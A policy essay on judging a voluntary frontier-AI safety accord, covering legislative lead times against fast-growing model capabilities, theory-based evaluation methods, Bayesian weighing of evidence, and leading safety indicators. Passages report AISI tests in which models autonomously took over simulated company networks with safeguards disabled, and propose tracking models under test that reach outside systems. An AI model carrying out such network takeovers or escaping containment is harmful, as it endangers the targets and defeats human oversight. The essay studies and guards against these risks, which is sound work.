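The example uses optimistic durations for legislation. With the durations of the device-security law, the sum is 6 + 3 + 34 + 17 = 60 months, so an evaluation that began on the regime's first day would lead to binding rules only at the end of year five. With the 18-month delay in the SAFE AI Act, the sum is 39 months.

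### How fast dangerous abilities are growing

The best dated evidence on H concerns cyberattacks, because the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has repeatedly tested whether models can take over whole simulated company networks without human help. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's model did significantly better than earlier models on these simulations and was the first to take over a small, weakly defended network. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later a newer version took over that network in six of ten attempts, and another network that no model had beaten before in three of ten.

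The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and had no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had beaten it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

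The conditions favoured the models, because the institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. The April and December networks are also too different to calculate a growth rate from. Still, in eight months models went from first beating a weakly defended network to reliably beating a hardened one. The result also matters for E, because a test that takes evaluators five months to build may be obsolete on first use.

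AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete alone. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Two later models exceeded both trends, though it is unclear whether they mark a new one. Over the 33 months of the worked example, doubling every eight months would multiply task length by about 17, and doubling every 4.7 months by about 130. Task length is not a measure of harm, and either trend could end sooner, but a law drafted for the models of month 9 would apply to very different models by the time it took effect.

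Evidence about AI development as a whole comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The benchmark estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when other developers' models were included. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

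Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The direction is easier to confirm. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration on several public measures from 2024, but it notes that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose results are hard to verify.

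An acceleration shortens H directly. If a forecaster who assumed the pace of 2024 and 2025 put a dangerous ability 60 months away, it would arrive in 46 months at 1.3 times that pace, 30 months at twice the pace, and 20 months at three times the pace. The 33-month plan would be in time at 1.3 times the pace but too late at twice the pace, so METR's range of uncertainty includes the point at which the plan stops working.

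For cyberattacks, the inequality may already have failed. In mid-November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated "Critical" for cyber ability, and the public is relying on safeguards that AISI's tests left out. AISI estimated from data up to February 2026 that models anyone can download trailed the best ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that gap held, a downloadable model of similar ability would appear between March and June 2027, though AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether downloadable models will match the latest jumps. No ordinary statute could be in force that soon, so a government has to rely on faster measures against this danger, including better defences for likely targets.

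### If nobody can date the harm

A sceptic can fairly object that H is unknowable. The institute revised its estimate of the doubling time by almost half within three months, and its chief executive misjudged how long a test would last. People who cannot forecast a test result a few months ahead are unlikely to predict when a catastrophe will happen, which also depends on who obtains a model, what they want and how well their targets are protected. An early date may be wrong too, and could push a legislature into passing a bad law.

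This is a good objection to any plan that depends on a single date, but it does not justify waiting until year five, because that schedule also relies on a forecast. With a lead time of 27 months, a review that reports in month 60 is in time only if serious harm stays unlikely for 87 months, which is more than seven years.

Officials can compare schedules with only a range of dates for when serious harm will become likely. Suppose advisers agree only that this will happen between month 24 and month 72, and treat every month in between as equally plausible. The table compares four plans, and the first three use the 27-month lead time. The fourth assumes that officials draft and consult on a bill while the evaluation is running, which cuts the time for legislation to six months and for preparation to three.

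| Plan | Replacement in force | Chance of being in time |
|---|---|---|
| Review reports in month 60 | Month 87 | 0% |
| Review reports in month 24 | Month 51 | 44% |
| Evidence collected from the first day | Month 33 | 81% |
| Evidence collected from the first day, bill drafted in advance | Month 18 | 100% |

The percentages depend on the assumption of an even spread, but the year-five review fails either way because it misses every date in the range. Advisers who disagree about whether harm is two years away or six can still agree to reject that review. Someone who expects no serious harm for a decade can defend it, but must explain why the recent pace of progress will not continue or will not matter.

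After six months, evaluators can see who has joined, which dated promises companies have kept and whether the promises are strong enough on paper, but they will know little about results. A regime that is sound in month 6 may also be out of date by month 20. The evaluation therefore has to be repeated. With yearly reports, though, a failure that begins just after one report can go unnoticed for nearly 12 months before the lead time starts.

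### Shortening the lead time

Better forecasts help a government choose among the plans it has, but they do not bring any law into force sooner. If new evidence narrowed the range to months 24 to 30, ministers would know the 33-month plan would be late. The 18-month plan would be in time with or without the research. Under the even spread, each month cut from the 33-month plan's lead time raises its chance of success by about two percentage points.

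Drafting the bill in advance saves the most time, because it removes much of the wait, which lasted 22 months for device security. Britain's Coronavirus Act went through Parliament in less than a week in March 2020, partly because officials had already drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic. But that speed reduced scrutiny, and the emergency had already begun. With a voluntary regime, a government can publish its draft bill while things are calm and let companies and critics argue over it during the evaluation. The draft will become outdated, so officials have to revise it after each evaluation.

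Evaluators can shorten E by keeping tests and access arrangements ready. The institute had already built the network and agreed access with OpenAI, so it could test GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and publish its results 18 days later. Starting from scratch takes longer, even with a company's cooperation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after that date.

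Legislators can also bring different parts of a law into force at different speeds, as the SAFE AI Act would with its halting orders, or pass a standby power before they need it. A halting order shortens F but not E, because somebody must still know which model is dangerous. The Act would also push H further away. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let the government's testing centre require companies to set limits on how fast capabilities grow, but that power would be among the measures that take 18 months to start.

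Companies usually ask for a long transition. They may need one for new duties, but the case is much weaker where a law only makes existing promises binding. A signatory that says it already tests its models and employs an outside auditor should not need 18 months to begin complying.

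## Writing down how the regime is meant to work and testing each step

An evaluator who has nine months to judge an AI accord can write down the steps by which it should make people safer, and check each step when it is due. The evaluator can't rely on seeing whether serious harm declines, because nine months without serious harm are likely whether or not the accord works. If a company hires an auditor who never gets to see its models, for example, the evaluator can tell that the audit step has failed without waiting for a catastrophe.

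Evaluators call this theory-based evaluation. The "theory" is a theory of change, a written list of the steps from a policy to its intended result, with the assumption behind each step.

### Why nobody can run an experiment on the accord

The usual way to measure a policy's effect is to compare the people or firms it reaches with similar ones it does not. The *Magenta Book*, the UK government's central guidance on evaluation, describes when this is feasible. Comparison becomes difficult when a policy changes as it goes along, starts everywhere at once, reaches too few participants, or begins before anyone collects data. The White House accord has all four problems because six companies signed it on the same day, they agreed to keep developing its standards together, and nobody published a baseline.

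For policies like this, the government recommends theory-based methods, in which evaluators test whether strong enough evidence supports each step in the chain and whether they can rule out other explanations for the result. The current edition of the Magenta Book dates from May 2026. According to the Civil Service blog's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026), the Evaluation Task Force, a joint unit of the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, led the revision. For policies in complex systems, the new edition still refers evaluators to the Treasury's 2020 supplementary guide, *Handling Complexity in Evaluation*. Frontier AI is such a system because developers react to one another, to the government and to what they find their latest model can do.

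The UK government's *Magenta Book Annex A* (2026) describes each of these methods and warns that none gives a precise estimate of the size of an effect. An evaluator might be able to conclude that audits changed release decisions at two companies, but not that the accord cut the risk of a crippling cyberattack by 12 per cent. A minister can usually decide whether to replace the regime without that figure.

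### The chain behind the accord

A theory of change normally runs from inputs, such as money and staff, through outputs and outcomes to the final impact. The UK government advises evaluators to draw it up with the people who designed the policy, those who carry it out, those it should benefit and interest groups. For the accord, that means White House officials, the companies' safety staff, auditors and directors, but also critics of self-regulation and the hospitals or banks that a misused model might harm. If only the signatories help draw it up, they will probably leave out the steps where they expect to fail.

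The accord's four layers imply such a chain, although its published text doesn't state one. A company forms a safety team, the team finds problems, an outside auditor confirms them, the board learns of them, the company delays or fixes the model, and harm decreases. The table gives the assumption behind each step, an observation that would show the step had failed, and the earliest date anyone could make that observation.

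| Step | Assumption | Observation that would show it broken | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company forms a safety team | The team has staff, powers or access to models that the company's existing teams lacked | The company names no team, or renames one that had the same head, staff and powers before 29 September 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| The team finds problems | Its tests can detect dangerous behaviour, and its staff feel free to record what they find | An outside tester finds a serious flaw in a new model, and the team's records do not mention it | February 2027 |
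| An outside auditor confirms them | The auditor can examine models, logs and staff, and will give bad news to a paying client | The contract keeps the auditor away from models in training, or no auditor has reported by a date the evaluator sets | January 2027 for the contract, mid-2027 for the report |
| The board learns of them | The committee receives findings that managers have not softened | The committee has not met, or its papers omit a serious finding | 1 February 2027 |
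| The company delays or fixes the model | Directors can override commercial pressure | The company releases a model while a serious finding remains open | The first major release after the committee meets, so February 2027 at best |
| Harm falls | The problems that companies fix are the ones that would have hurt people, and no other developer's model does the same damage | A serious incident exploits a weakness that both the team and the auditor had judged safe | Any day for an incident, but years for a measurable fall |

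Some of these dates come from the companies' own deadlines, and others are estimates. The February date for an outside tester assumes that a signatory releases a model in January and that a body such as the AI Security Institute tests it within weeks, as it did with GPT-6.2 Astra. The audit reports have no deadline, so the evaluator has to choose one. 30 June 2027 would be reasonable. It gives an auditor six months and leaves three more before the end of September 2027, the deadline for ministers in the worked example of a 33-month plan.

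Several of the observations depend on internal records: the team's log, the audit contract and the committee's papers. None of the four commitments requires a company to show these records to the government. An evaluator who cannot get them should mark the step as untested, not as passed.

### Where the wording and the chain part company

Comparing the chain with the accord's text reveals two gaps before any evidence comes in. One concerns the auditor. Under the accord, as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), auditors are to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended." An auditor could do that without ever checking a particular problem in a particular model, and a control could work exactly as intended but never have been intended to catch the dangerous behaviour.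 For the chain to hold, auditors would also have to repeat the tests for a sample of the team's findings and of the models it cleared.

The other gap is that the accord never requires companies to delay a release. They have to ensure only that issues are "remediated", which they can do by patching the model after release. A patch may be good enough for a chatbot that runs on the company's own computers, but not for a model whose weights people have already downloaded. An evaluator should therefore ask each company when a serious finding would stop a release, and record a missing answer as a weakness in the promise itself.

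The UK government recommends process evaluation, the study of how a policy was carried out, partly because it can show whether a disappointing result comes from the policy's design or its delivery. For example, delivery has failed if a board committee never meets, but the design is at fault if the committee meets, reads an alarming report and lets the release go ahead because nothing in the accord requires otherwise.

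### Long chains, short cuts and side effects

A chain of steps can be much less plausible than each step on its own. If, for illustration, each of the five steps up to the release decision has an 80 per cent chance of holding, provided the previous step held, the chance that all five hold is about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). An official who finds each step fairly convincing may therefore be too confident in the accord.

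The calculation wrongly assumes that the chain is the only route to a safer model. A safety team can find a flaw and have engineers repair it without an auditor or a director hearing about it. If the audit step is broken, the audit adds nothing, but the model may still become safer. Evaluators should add these shortcuts to the diagram. Otherwise, they may conclude that the whole regime is useless when only one layer is, or credit the accord with repairs that the company's engineers would have made anyway.

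The government also suggests writing a negative programme theory, a list of reasons why the steps might not happen. The list should include ways the accord could make things worse. Staff might log fewer problems once they know that auditors, and perhaps lawyers in a later court case, will read the log. A clean audit could help a sales team argue for an earlier release. Legislators might drop a bill because the companies appear to be dealing with the problem themselves. An evaluator can look for the effect on staff fairly early, by checking whether they log fewer problems after auditors start work while outside testers find as many as before.

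### Contribution analysis

With a chain in place, evaluators still need a disciplined way of deciding whether the policy contributed to a change. John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, developed contribution analysis for this purpose, and his 2008 brief on the method sets out six steps. Applied to the accord, they would run as follows:

1. Define the question of cause. For example, did the accord lead a company to postpone a model in the spring of 2027?
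2. Write the theory of change, with the risks to each step and the other things that could have produced the same postponement.
3. Gather the evidence that already exists, such as public statements, earlier safety policies and incident reports.
4. Put together the "contribution story", the best current account of what the accord did, and look for its weakest points.
5. Collect new evidence on the weak points, for instance by interviewing the people who made the decision.
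6. Revise the story, and go back to the fourth step if it is still weak.

The list of other possible causes matters most. On 28 September 2026, the day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model." The accord's audits and committees cannot have caused that decision, because they did not exist. An evaluator who began work in October and found OpenAI behaving cautiously might easily have credited the accord. Rugaber and colleagues also note that companies were already taking some of the promised measures or had promised them before. Any later delay at OpenAI therefore has at least one other possible explanation,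 that the company would have delayed anyway.

According to the UK government's annex, an evaluator can reasonably claim that a policy contributed to the results if the theory is plausible and at least some of the key players agree with it, the activities took place as planned, the expected results followed, and the evaluator has assessed the other influences. The method suits a policy that the government could not phase in or test on a random sample, and it costs little to start because much of the early work uses existing documents.

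Contribution analysis can mislead because a well-told story feels like proof. If the key players who agree with the theory are the six signatories, their agreement is weak evidence for it. The annex also warns that contribution analysis deals with average effects, so evaluators should not use it where participants carry out a policy in very different ways. The six companies write their own control standards and hire their own auditors, so one analysis covering all of them would describe a typical signatory that does not exist. Six short analyses that evaluators can compare would be better.

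### Realist evaluation

Those comparisons are the subject of realist evaluation, which Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley set out in their 1997 book *Realistic Evaluation*. They argued that a policy works by changing the reasons or resources of the people it reaches, and that whether those people then act differently depends on their circumstances. Evaluators express this as context plus mechanism equals outcome.

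Their best-known example is closed-circuit television in car parks. Cameras do not physically stop break-ins, but they might reduce them because thieves fear being caught, because guards can reach the scene sooner, or because drivers feel safer and use the car park more, which means more witnesses. Each mechanism needs a different context. Guards can only arrive sooner if they are already nearby, and extra witnesses make little difference in a car park that is busy all day. A council cannot tell from the average fall in thefts alone whether cameras would work in its own car park.

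To use the method, an evaluator writes several such statements, collects evidence on each and rewrites the ones that fail. Two statements about the accord might read:

- In a company that is selling shares to the public (context), directors who receive a written safety finding fear that investors will sue if they ignore it (mechanism), so they hold the model back (outcome).
- In a company whose chief executive controls the shareholder vote (context), directors know that he can replace them (mechanism), so a written finding does not change the release date (outcome).

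Both contexts exist. Anthropic's prospectus for its share offering warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to a Reuters report that Duball cites, and Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta. If the two statements are right, the same kind of board committee will work at one signatory and do very little at another. The government would learn more from knowing why than from an average across signatories, especially when deciding which other companies to invite.

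The method's weakness is that six companies differ in dozens of ways, so an evaluator who sees that three delayed models and three did not can always find some feature shared by the three that delayed and call it the context. A statement invented after looking at all six is untested until it correctly predicts how a company will behave at its next release, or how a seventh signatory will behave. The annex adds that realist evaluations take a lot of time and expertise and may not produce an estimate of the average net effect. With a decision due in nine months, a government can probably test only two or three statements, chosen because the answer would change what it does.

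### Process tracing

In process tracing, an evaluator takes a single event, such as a postponed release, lists every possible explanation for it, and works out what traces each would have left. Evidence that would exist under every explanation is of little use for choosing between them. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera gave the tests for weighing this evidence the names that evaluators still use.

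A hoop test checks for evidence that must exist if an explanation is true. For example, if an audit caused the postponement, the auditor's finding must have come before the decision. If it came after, the explanation is almost certainly false. An earlier finding supports the explanation only a little, because many other things also happened before the decision.

A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very unlikely if the explanation were false. An example would be minutes in which the board committee postpones the release and gives the auditor's finding as its reason. If no such minutes exist, the explanation is only slightly weaker, because the directors may have agreed by phone. A press release praising the auditors would be weaker evidence, called a straw in the wind, and its presence or absence would barely change the judgement.

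The annex gives the example of a civil-society campaign on health care in Ghana. Barbara Befani and Gavin Stedman-Bryce used process tracing to test whether the campaign had influenced government policy. There was only one campaign and one government, so they had nothing to compare it with. Evaluators of the accord will be in much the same position whenever a signatory makes an important decision about a particular model.

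Evaluators who use this method can mistake one cause for the only cause. Good evidence that the audit mattered does not rule out that a lawsuit or an angry customer mattered too. The choice of cases can also bias the result. An evaluator who traces only postponed releases will learn how the accord succeeds but not how it fails. For every postponement, it would be sensible to trace at least one release that went ahead despite an open finding.

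Companies will also learn which documents count as evidence. Once the government treats meeting minutes that mention the auditor as proof that the accord is working, company secretaries have a reason to mention the auditor, and the minutes become much weaker as smoking-gun evidence.

### Bayes' rule applied to one step

Evaluators can quantify that loss of force with Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that gives how confident someone should be in a claim after seeing new evidence. The calculation uses their confidence beforehand (the prior), the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

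Take the claim that audits change release decisions at a particular company. The evidence would be an audit-driven delay, meaning a postponement for which the company's records give an auditor's finding as the reason. **All the numbers in this example are invented.** Suppose the evaluator starts with a prior of 0.5. If audits do change decisions, the chance of observing such a delay during the evaluation is 0.3, since the auditor may find nothing serious in that time. If they do not, the chance is 0.02, to allow for a company that blames the auditor for a delay it wanted for other reasons. If the evaluator observes a delay, the new confidence is

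(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.15 / 0.16 = 0.94

If the evaluator observes no delay, the probabilities become 0.7 and 0.98:

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.35 / 0.84 = 0.42

One delay almost settles the matter, while its absence hardly changes anything. That is the pattern of a smoking gun. People who began with different opinions would move in the same direction, though not to the same place:

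| Prior confidence that audits change decisions | After an audit-driven delay | After no delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (a sceptic) | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 (a supporter) | 0.98 | 0.74 |

The answer depends most on the chance of a false signal. If companies learn to credit their auditors for ordinary delays, and that chance rises from 0.02 to 0.2, the same observation raises a prior of 0.5 only to 0.60. Counting every safety delay would be even less informative. Companies sometimes stop a rollout without any accord, as OpenAI's decision in September shows, so such a delay would be nearly as likely if the audits were useless.

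A government that wants early warning of failure should pay more attention to the result that lowers confidence, which is a period without a delay. One such period is weak evidence, but the evidence accumulates. If the auditor had a fair chance to cause a delay in each of four separate releases and caused none, confidence would fall from 0.5 to 0.21, provided the four cases are independent. Four major releases could take a year or more at some companies.

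A hoop test can detect failure faster. Suppose the evaluator checks whether the auditor's findings reached the board committee in writing before the release decision. Using invented numbers again, say the probability of this is 0.95 if audits change decisions and 0.5 if they do not. Finding the papers raises confidence that audits change decisions from 0.5 to only 0.66, but their absence cuts it to 0.09. An evaluation designed to catch a failing regime should therefore spend more of its time looking for evidence that a working regime would almost certainly leave behind than looking for proof of success.

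The annex suggests taking the probabilities from data where available, from computer simulations or from the pooled judgement of experts. The accord will have to rely on judgement, at least at first, so a figure such as 0.94 will look more exact than the guesses behind it. The UK government itself warns that formulas can make findings harder for readers to follow. Publishing the guesses alongside the result would be fair, and would let a reader who thinks 0.02 is too generous to the companies try another number and see whether the conclusion still holds.

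### Can a chain explain any result?

A sceptic may say that this proves very little, because a plausible chain can be made to fit whatever happens. If auditors report few problems, a supporter of the accord will conclude that the companies' controls work, and if they report dozens, that the audits work. Opponents can likewise read few problems as a sign of tame auditors and many as a sign of reckless companies.

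The objection is right about evaluations in which somebody interprets the evidence after it arrives. Evaluators can guard against this by writing down in advance, with a date, which observation would count against their hypothesis. Bayes' rule shows why this matters. If one result would raise confidence, the opposite result must lower it, so a supporter who expects to feel more confident after either result has made a mistake. In the example, the overall chance of seeing an audit-driven delay is 0.16. Seeing one would raise the evaluator's confidence to 0.9375, and not seeing one would lower it to 0.4167. Weighting these by their chances gives 0.16 × 0.9375 + 0.84 × 0.4167 = 0.5, the confidence the evaluator started with.

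Writing down what would count as failure doesn't help if the author picks something that will never occur, such as "no signatory holds any meeting about safety", even if the test is dated and checkable. The annex describes a method that helps with this, called contribution tracing. Before collecting evidence, evaluators hold a "trial" at which everyone with a stake in the policy agrees what would prove or disprove the claim, and critical friends argue for the rival explanations. For the accord, both the companies and their critics should take part. A test is probably a good one if the companies accept that failing it would count against them and the critics accept that passing it would count in the companies' favour. The government could then publish the agreed tests, in line with the UK government's advice that evaluations of high-profile policies should be more transparent than most.

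The Magenta Book advises evaluators to keep developing the theory as evidence comes in, which is in tension with keeping the tests fixed. Evaluators should change a theory that turns out to be wrong, but they can also use repeated revisions to excuse a failing policy. Suppose that no auditor has reported by 30 June 2027, and a supporter argues that the accord works through the companies' internal teams and never really needed the audits. That may be true, but it is a new theory, so the evaluator should give it a new date and a new way to fail. For example, it could fail if a release goes ahead by the end of September over the internal team's written objection. The published record should still show the audit step as broken.

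## Choosing indicators that move before harm does

An evaluator can check each step in the accord's chain only when it falls due, and some steps fall due months apart. In between, the evaluator needs a few numbers to follow each month that will get worse while there is still time to act. A leading indicator, such as the share of a town's smoke alarms with flat batteries, moves before the harm it warns of. A lagging indicator, such as the number of deaths in house fires, moves only once harm has occurred. Engineers in the oil and chemical industries learned to use the two together after accidents at plants whose managers had been watching the wrong numbers.

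### What BP's managers were watching

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board urged BP to commission an independent panel, and BP appointed one under former Secretary of State James Baker. The panel examined how BP managed safety at all five of its US refineries, but had no mandate to find the cause of the explosion.

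*The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and failing alarms, which can cause a fire or explosion that kills many people. BP had greatly improved its personal injury rates and took this as a sign that process safety was acceptable too, which the panel found "created a false sense of confidence". The panel also found that BP's management system did not ensure that refineries complied on time with the company's own standards for equipment inspections, critical alarms and near-miss investigations. A count of overdue inspections would have given the board a much better measure of explosion risk than the injury rate did.

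The panel blamed BP's reliance on lagging indicators, but the sociologist Andrew Hopkins argues in *Thinking about process safety* (2009) that the trouble with the injury rate was that it measured the wrong danger, not that it lagged. By switching to a leading indicator of personal safety, such as the share of workers wearing hard hats, BP would have learned nothing about its pipes and valves. A lagging indicator of process safety, such as the number of small leaks and fires, would have served it better. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, likewise warns that nobody can infer a developing process safety problem from the rate of injuries that keep people off work.

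AI developers can make the same mistake. A company may halve the rate at which its chatbot insults users and present this as progress on safety, though the insult rate does not indicate whether the model can take over a hospital's network.

### A pair of indicators for every safeguard

In 2006, the year after the Texas City refinery explosion, Britain's Health and Safety Executive published a method for choosing better safety indicators, *Developing process safety indicators* (HSG254). Managers list what can go wrong, which controls prevent it and what each control should deliver. They then set one leading and one lagging indicator for every critical control, a pairing the regulator calls "dual assurance".

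In this method, a leading indicator comes from a routine check that people are carrying out an essential task as intended. A lagging indicator shows that a safeguard has failed, even if nobody was hurt. This meaning of "lagging" is wider than the usual one and includes near misses, which happen after a safeguard fails but before serious harm.

Take a safeguard that every AI developer needs, which is keeping a model under test away from real systems outside the company. The leading indicator could be the share of test environments whose isolation an engineer had checked before use. The lagging indicator could be the number of times a model under test reached an outside system anyway. An evaluator would read the two together:

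- If engineers check every environment and no model gets out, the safeguard is probably working.
- If engineers check every environment and models still get out, the checks are looking for the wrong weakness.
- If the checks lapse and no model gets out, the company has been lucky so far, and only the leading indicator gives any warning.

The regulator had the third case in mind when it wrote that chance alone often determines whether a failure ends in a minor event or a catastrophe.

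HSG254 also explains why audits alone are not enough. They may be too infrequent to detect a rapid decline, and auditors may verify that the right system exists without checking whether it delivers safety. Both warnings apply to the White House accord's audits of controls, which have no set dates. Numbers that a company updates monthly would fill some of the gap.

The American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's trade body, sorted indicators into four tiers. AIChE's *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators* describes tier 1 as major incidents, tier 2 as less severe ones, tier 3 as challenges to safety systems and tier 4 as lapses in operating discipline. The first two tiers are lagging indicators and the other two are leading. Keim, speaking for the institute, told the Chemical Safety Board that companies have to use all four. They have more freedom to define tiers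 3 and 4 because every site has different equipment and barriers.

The third edition of API's *Recommended Practice 754* describes tiers 1 and 2 as suitable for nationwide public reporting, and tiers 3 and 4 as intended for internal use at each site. The public therefore gets the indicators that move last. An evaluator of a voluntary AI regime should expect companies to propose the same division, and should ask for at least some of the early indicators before the regime begins.

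### Four tests for an indicator

An evaluator has to measure how far ahead of harm an indicator moves and compare that with the lead time. If a new law takes 27 months, as in the earlier worked example, an indicator that worsens three months before harm gives legislators too little time, though an official with a standby power to halt a model could still use it.

Whether an indicator tracks the risk is harder to judge. One test is whether it could improve while the danger grows. BP's injury rate fails this test, since a refinery can prevent falls and still let its pipes corrode.

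An indicator also has to be observable by somebody outside the company. If only the company can calculate it, the company can easily hide bad news, and a government that doubts the figure cannot check it.

Last, the evaluator should look for the easiest way a company could improve the indicator without reducing the risk. If that is much easier than reducing the risk, some companies will do it deliberately, and others will drift into it without intending to deceive.

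Few indicators pass all four tests. The earliest signs usually appear inside companies, where outsiders cannot see them, and companies can often fake the signs that outsiders can easily see.

### Britain's code for connected devices

The British code of practice for internet-connected consumer devices shows how one imperfect indicator can be enough to judge a voluntary regime. One of its 13 guidelines asked manufacturers to give security researchers a public way to report flaws. Such a route can be a single web page with an address and a promise to reply. Copper Horse, a security consultancy, has looked for these routes on manufacturers' websites every year since 2018, the year the government published the code. Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT*, give the whole series:

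| Year | Manufacturers with a public route for reporting flaws |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% |
| 2019 | 13.3% |
| 2020 | 18.9% |
| 2021 | 21.6% |
| 2022 | 27.1% |
| 2023 | 24.0% |
| 2024 | 35.6% |
| 2025 | 40.5% |

The indicator moves early, because if a manufacturer has no route for reporting flaws today, a flaw found next month may go unrepaired. Anyone with a web browser can check for a route. Copper Horse calls the lack of one an "insecurity canary". A manufacturer without a route probably neglects security in other ways, but one that has a route may still sell a baby monitor with a default password.

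Ministers began consulting on regulation in May 2019, less than seven months after publishing the code, and committed to it in January 2020. The UK government's *Government response to the Regulatory proposals for consumer Internet of Things* (2020) cites the 2018 survey, in which more than 90 per cent of 331 manufacturers lacked the reporting arrangements the government expected. That figure was a baseline, so it could not show whether the code was working. The second survey result reached the press in March 2020, when IoT Australia's *IoTSF makes a case for mandatory consumer IoT security* (2020) reported that 86.7 per cent of manufacturers still had no reporting route.

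The second measurement supported the ministers' judgment. The share of manufacturers with a reporting route had risen by 3.6 percentage points in a year, and at that pace they would not all have had one until about 2043. The government's 2016 cyber security strategy aimed for most new online products to be "secure by default" by 2021. For even half of the manufacturers to have a reporting route by then, the share would have had to rise by about 18 points a year. It was 21.6 per cent in 2021.

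An indicator that companies could satisfy within weeks is especially useful in a short trial. Manufacturers could fairly have complained that a year was too short to change passwords and software updates, which engineers build into devices that take years to design, but that objection has very little force for a web page. A company that has done nothing after a year has either not heard of the request or decided to ignore it, and both are bad signs for a voluntary regime.

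Uptake stayed slow while officials prepared the law. In July 2020, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the government still saw "significant shortcomings" in products on the market. A written statement to the UK Parliament in April 2021 described poor security practices as commonplace despite the code. *Government response to the call for views* (2021), published the same day, singled out companies that still used the same default password on every device and concluded that "the risk to consumers can no longer be tolerated".

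The figure fell in 2023 because Copper Horse had greatly enlarged its list, not because manufacturers had begun to withdraw their policies. Newcomers tend to do worse. Of the 68 manufacturers added in 2025, only 16 had a route. Copper Horse could identify the cause of the fall because it also tracked the original group separately, and that group had kept to its earlier trend. Evaluators of an AI regime will face the same problem when new signatories join, and should report the founding group's results separately.

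An indicator can also mislead if it counts every company equally, regardless of size. The list covers popular brands from around the world, many of them obscure. When the researchers sampled popular products at British retailers in 2025, more than a year after the British law took effect, 70 of 81 came from manufacturers with a reporting route. British shoppers were therefore much better protected than the global figure of 40.5 per cent suggests. The largest annual rise in the global figure, almost 12 percentage points, came in 2024, the year the law took effect, though the 2023 dip exaggerates it.

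### Six candidates for frontier AI

No one has published an equivalent yearly series for AI companies. The table applies the four tests to six numbers that a government could start collecting now.

| Indicator | How early it moves | How well it tracks the risk | Can outsiders observe it? | Cheapest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of frontier releases that an outside body tested beforehand | Before each release | Fairly well, if the results can change the release | Partly: the tester knows, and the public sees what the tester or company publishes | Call a new model an update, or submit a weaker version |
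| Days allowed for that testing | Very early, since a hurried company may cut time before it drops testing | Moderately, because good testers with ready tools need fewer days | Partly: the tester knows | Start the clock before the tester has full access |
| Safety-policy changes that weaken a commitment | Very early, sometimes before training starts | Moderately, because a company can also break a policy it has not changed | Yes, if somebody keeps the old versions | Write a vague policy from the start |
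| Delay in notifying incidents | After a safeguard fails, but often before serious harm | Well, for harms that begin in the same way | Only if the company discloses the dates | Define "incident" narrowly, or look for fewer |
| Audit findings left open | Before release | Very well, since each is a known weakness | No | Downgrade findings, or close them on paper |
| Share of frontier developers covered | Early, but it changes slowly | Weakly, unless weighted by capability | Yes | Sign easy promises, or define "frontier" to leave out absentees |

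The first two indicators should be read together, because a regime could report that outside testers saw every release while the time they had shrank from months to days. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers at OpenAI had days for checks that had earlier taken months. But a raw count of days can mislead. The AI Security Institute needed only four days for GPT-6.2 Astra because its test network was ready. A better measure would be the days a company allowed as a share of the days the tester asked for. The tester can supply both numbers, and a company can't improve the ratio by choosing a tester with quick tools.

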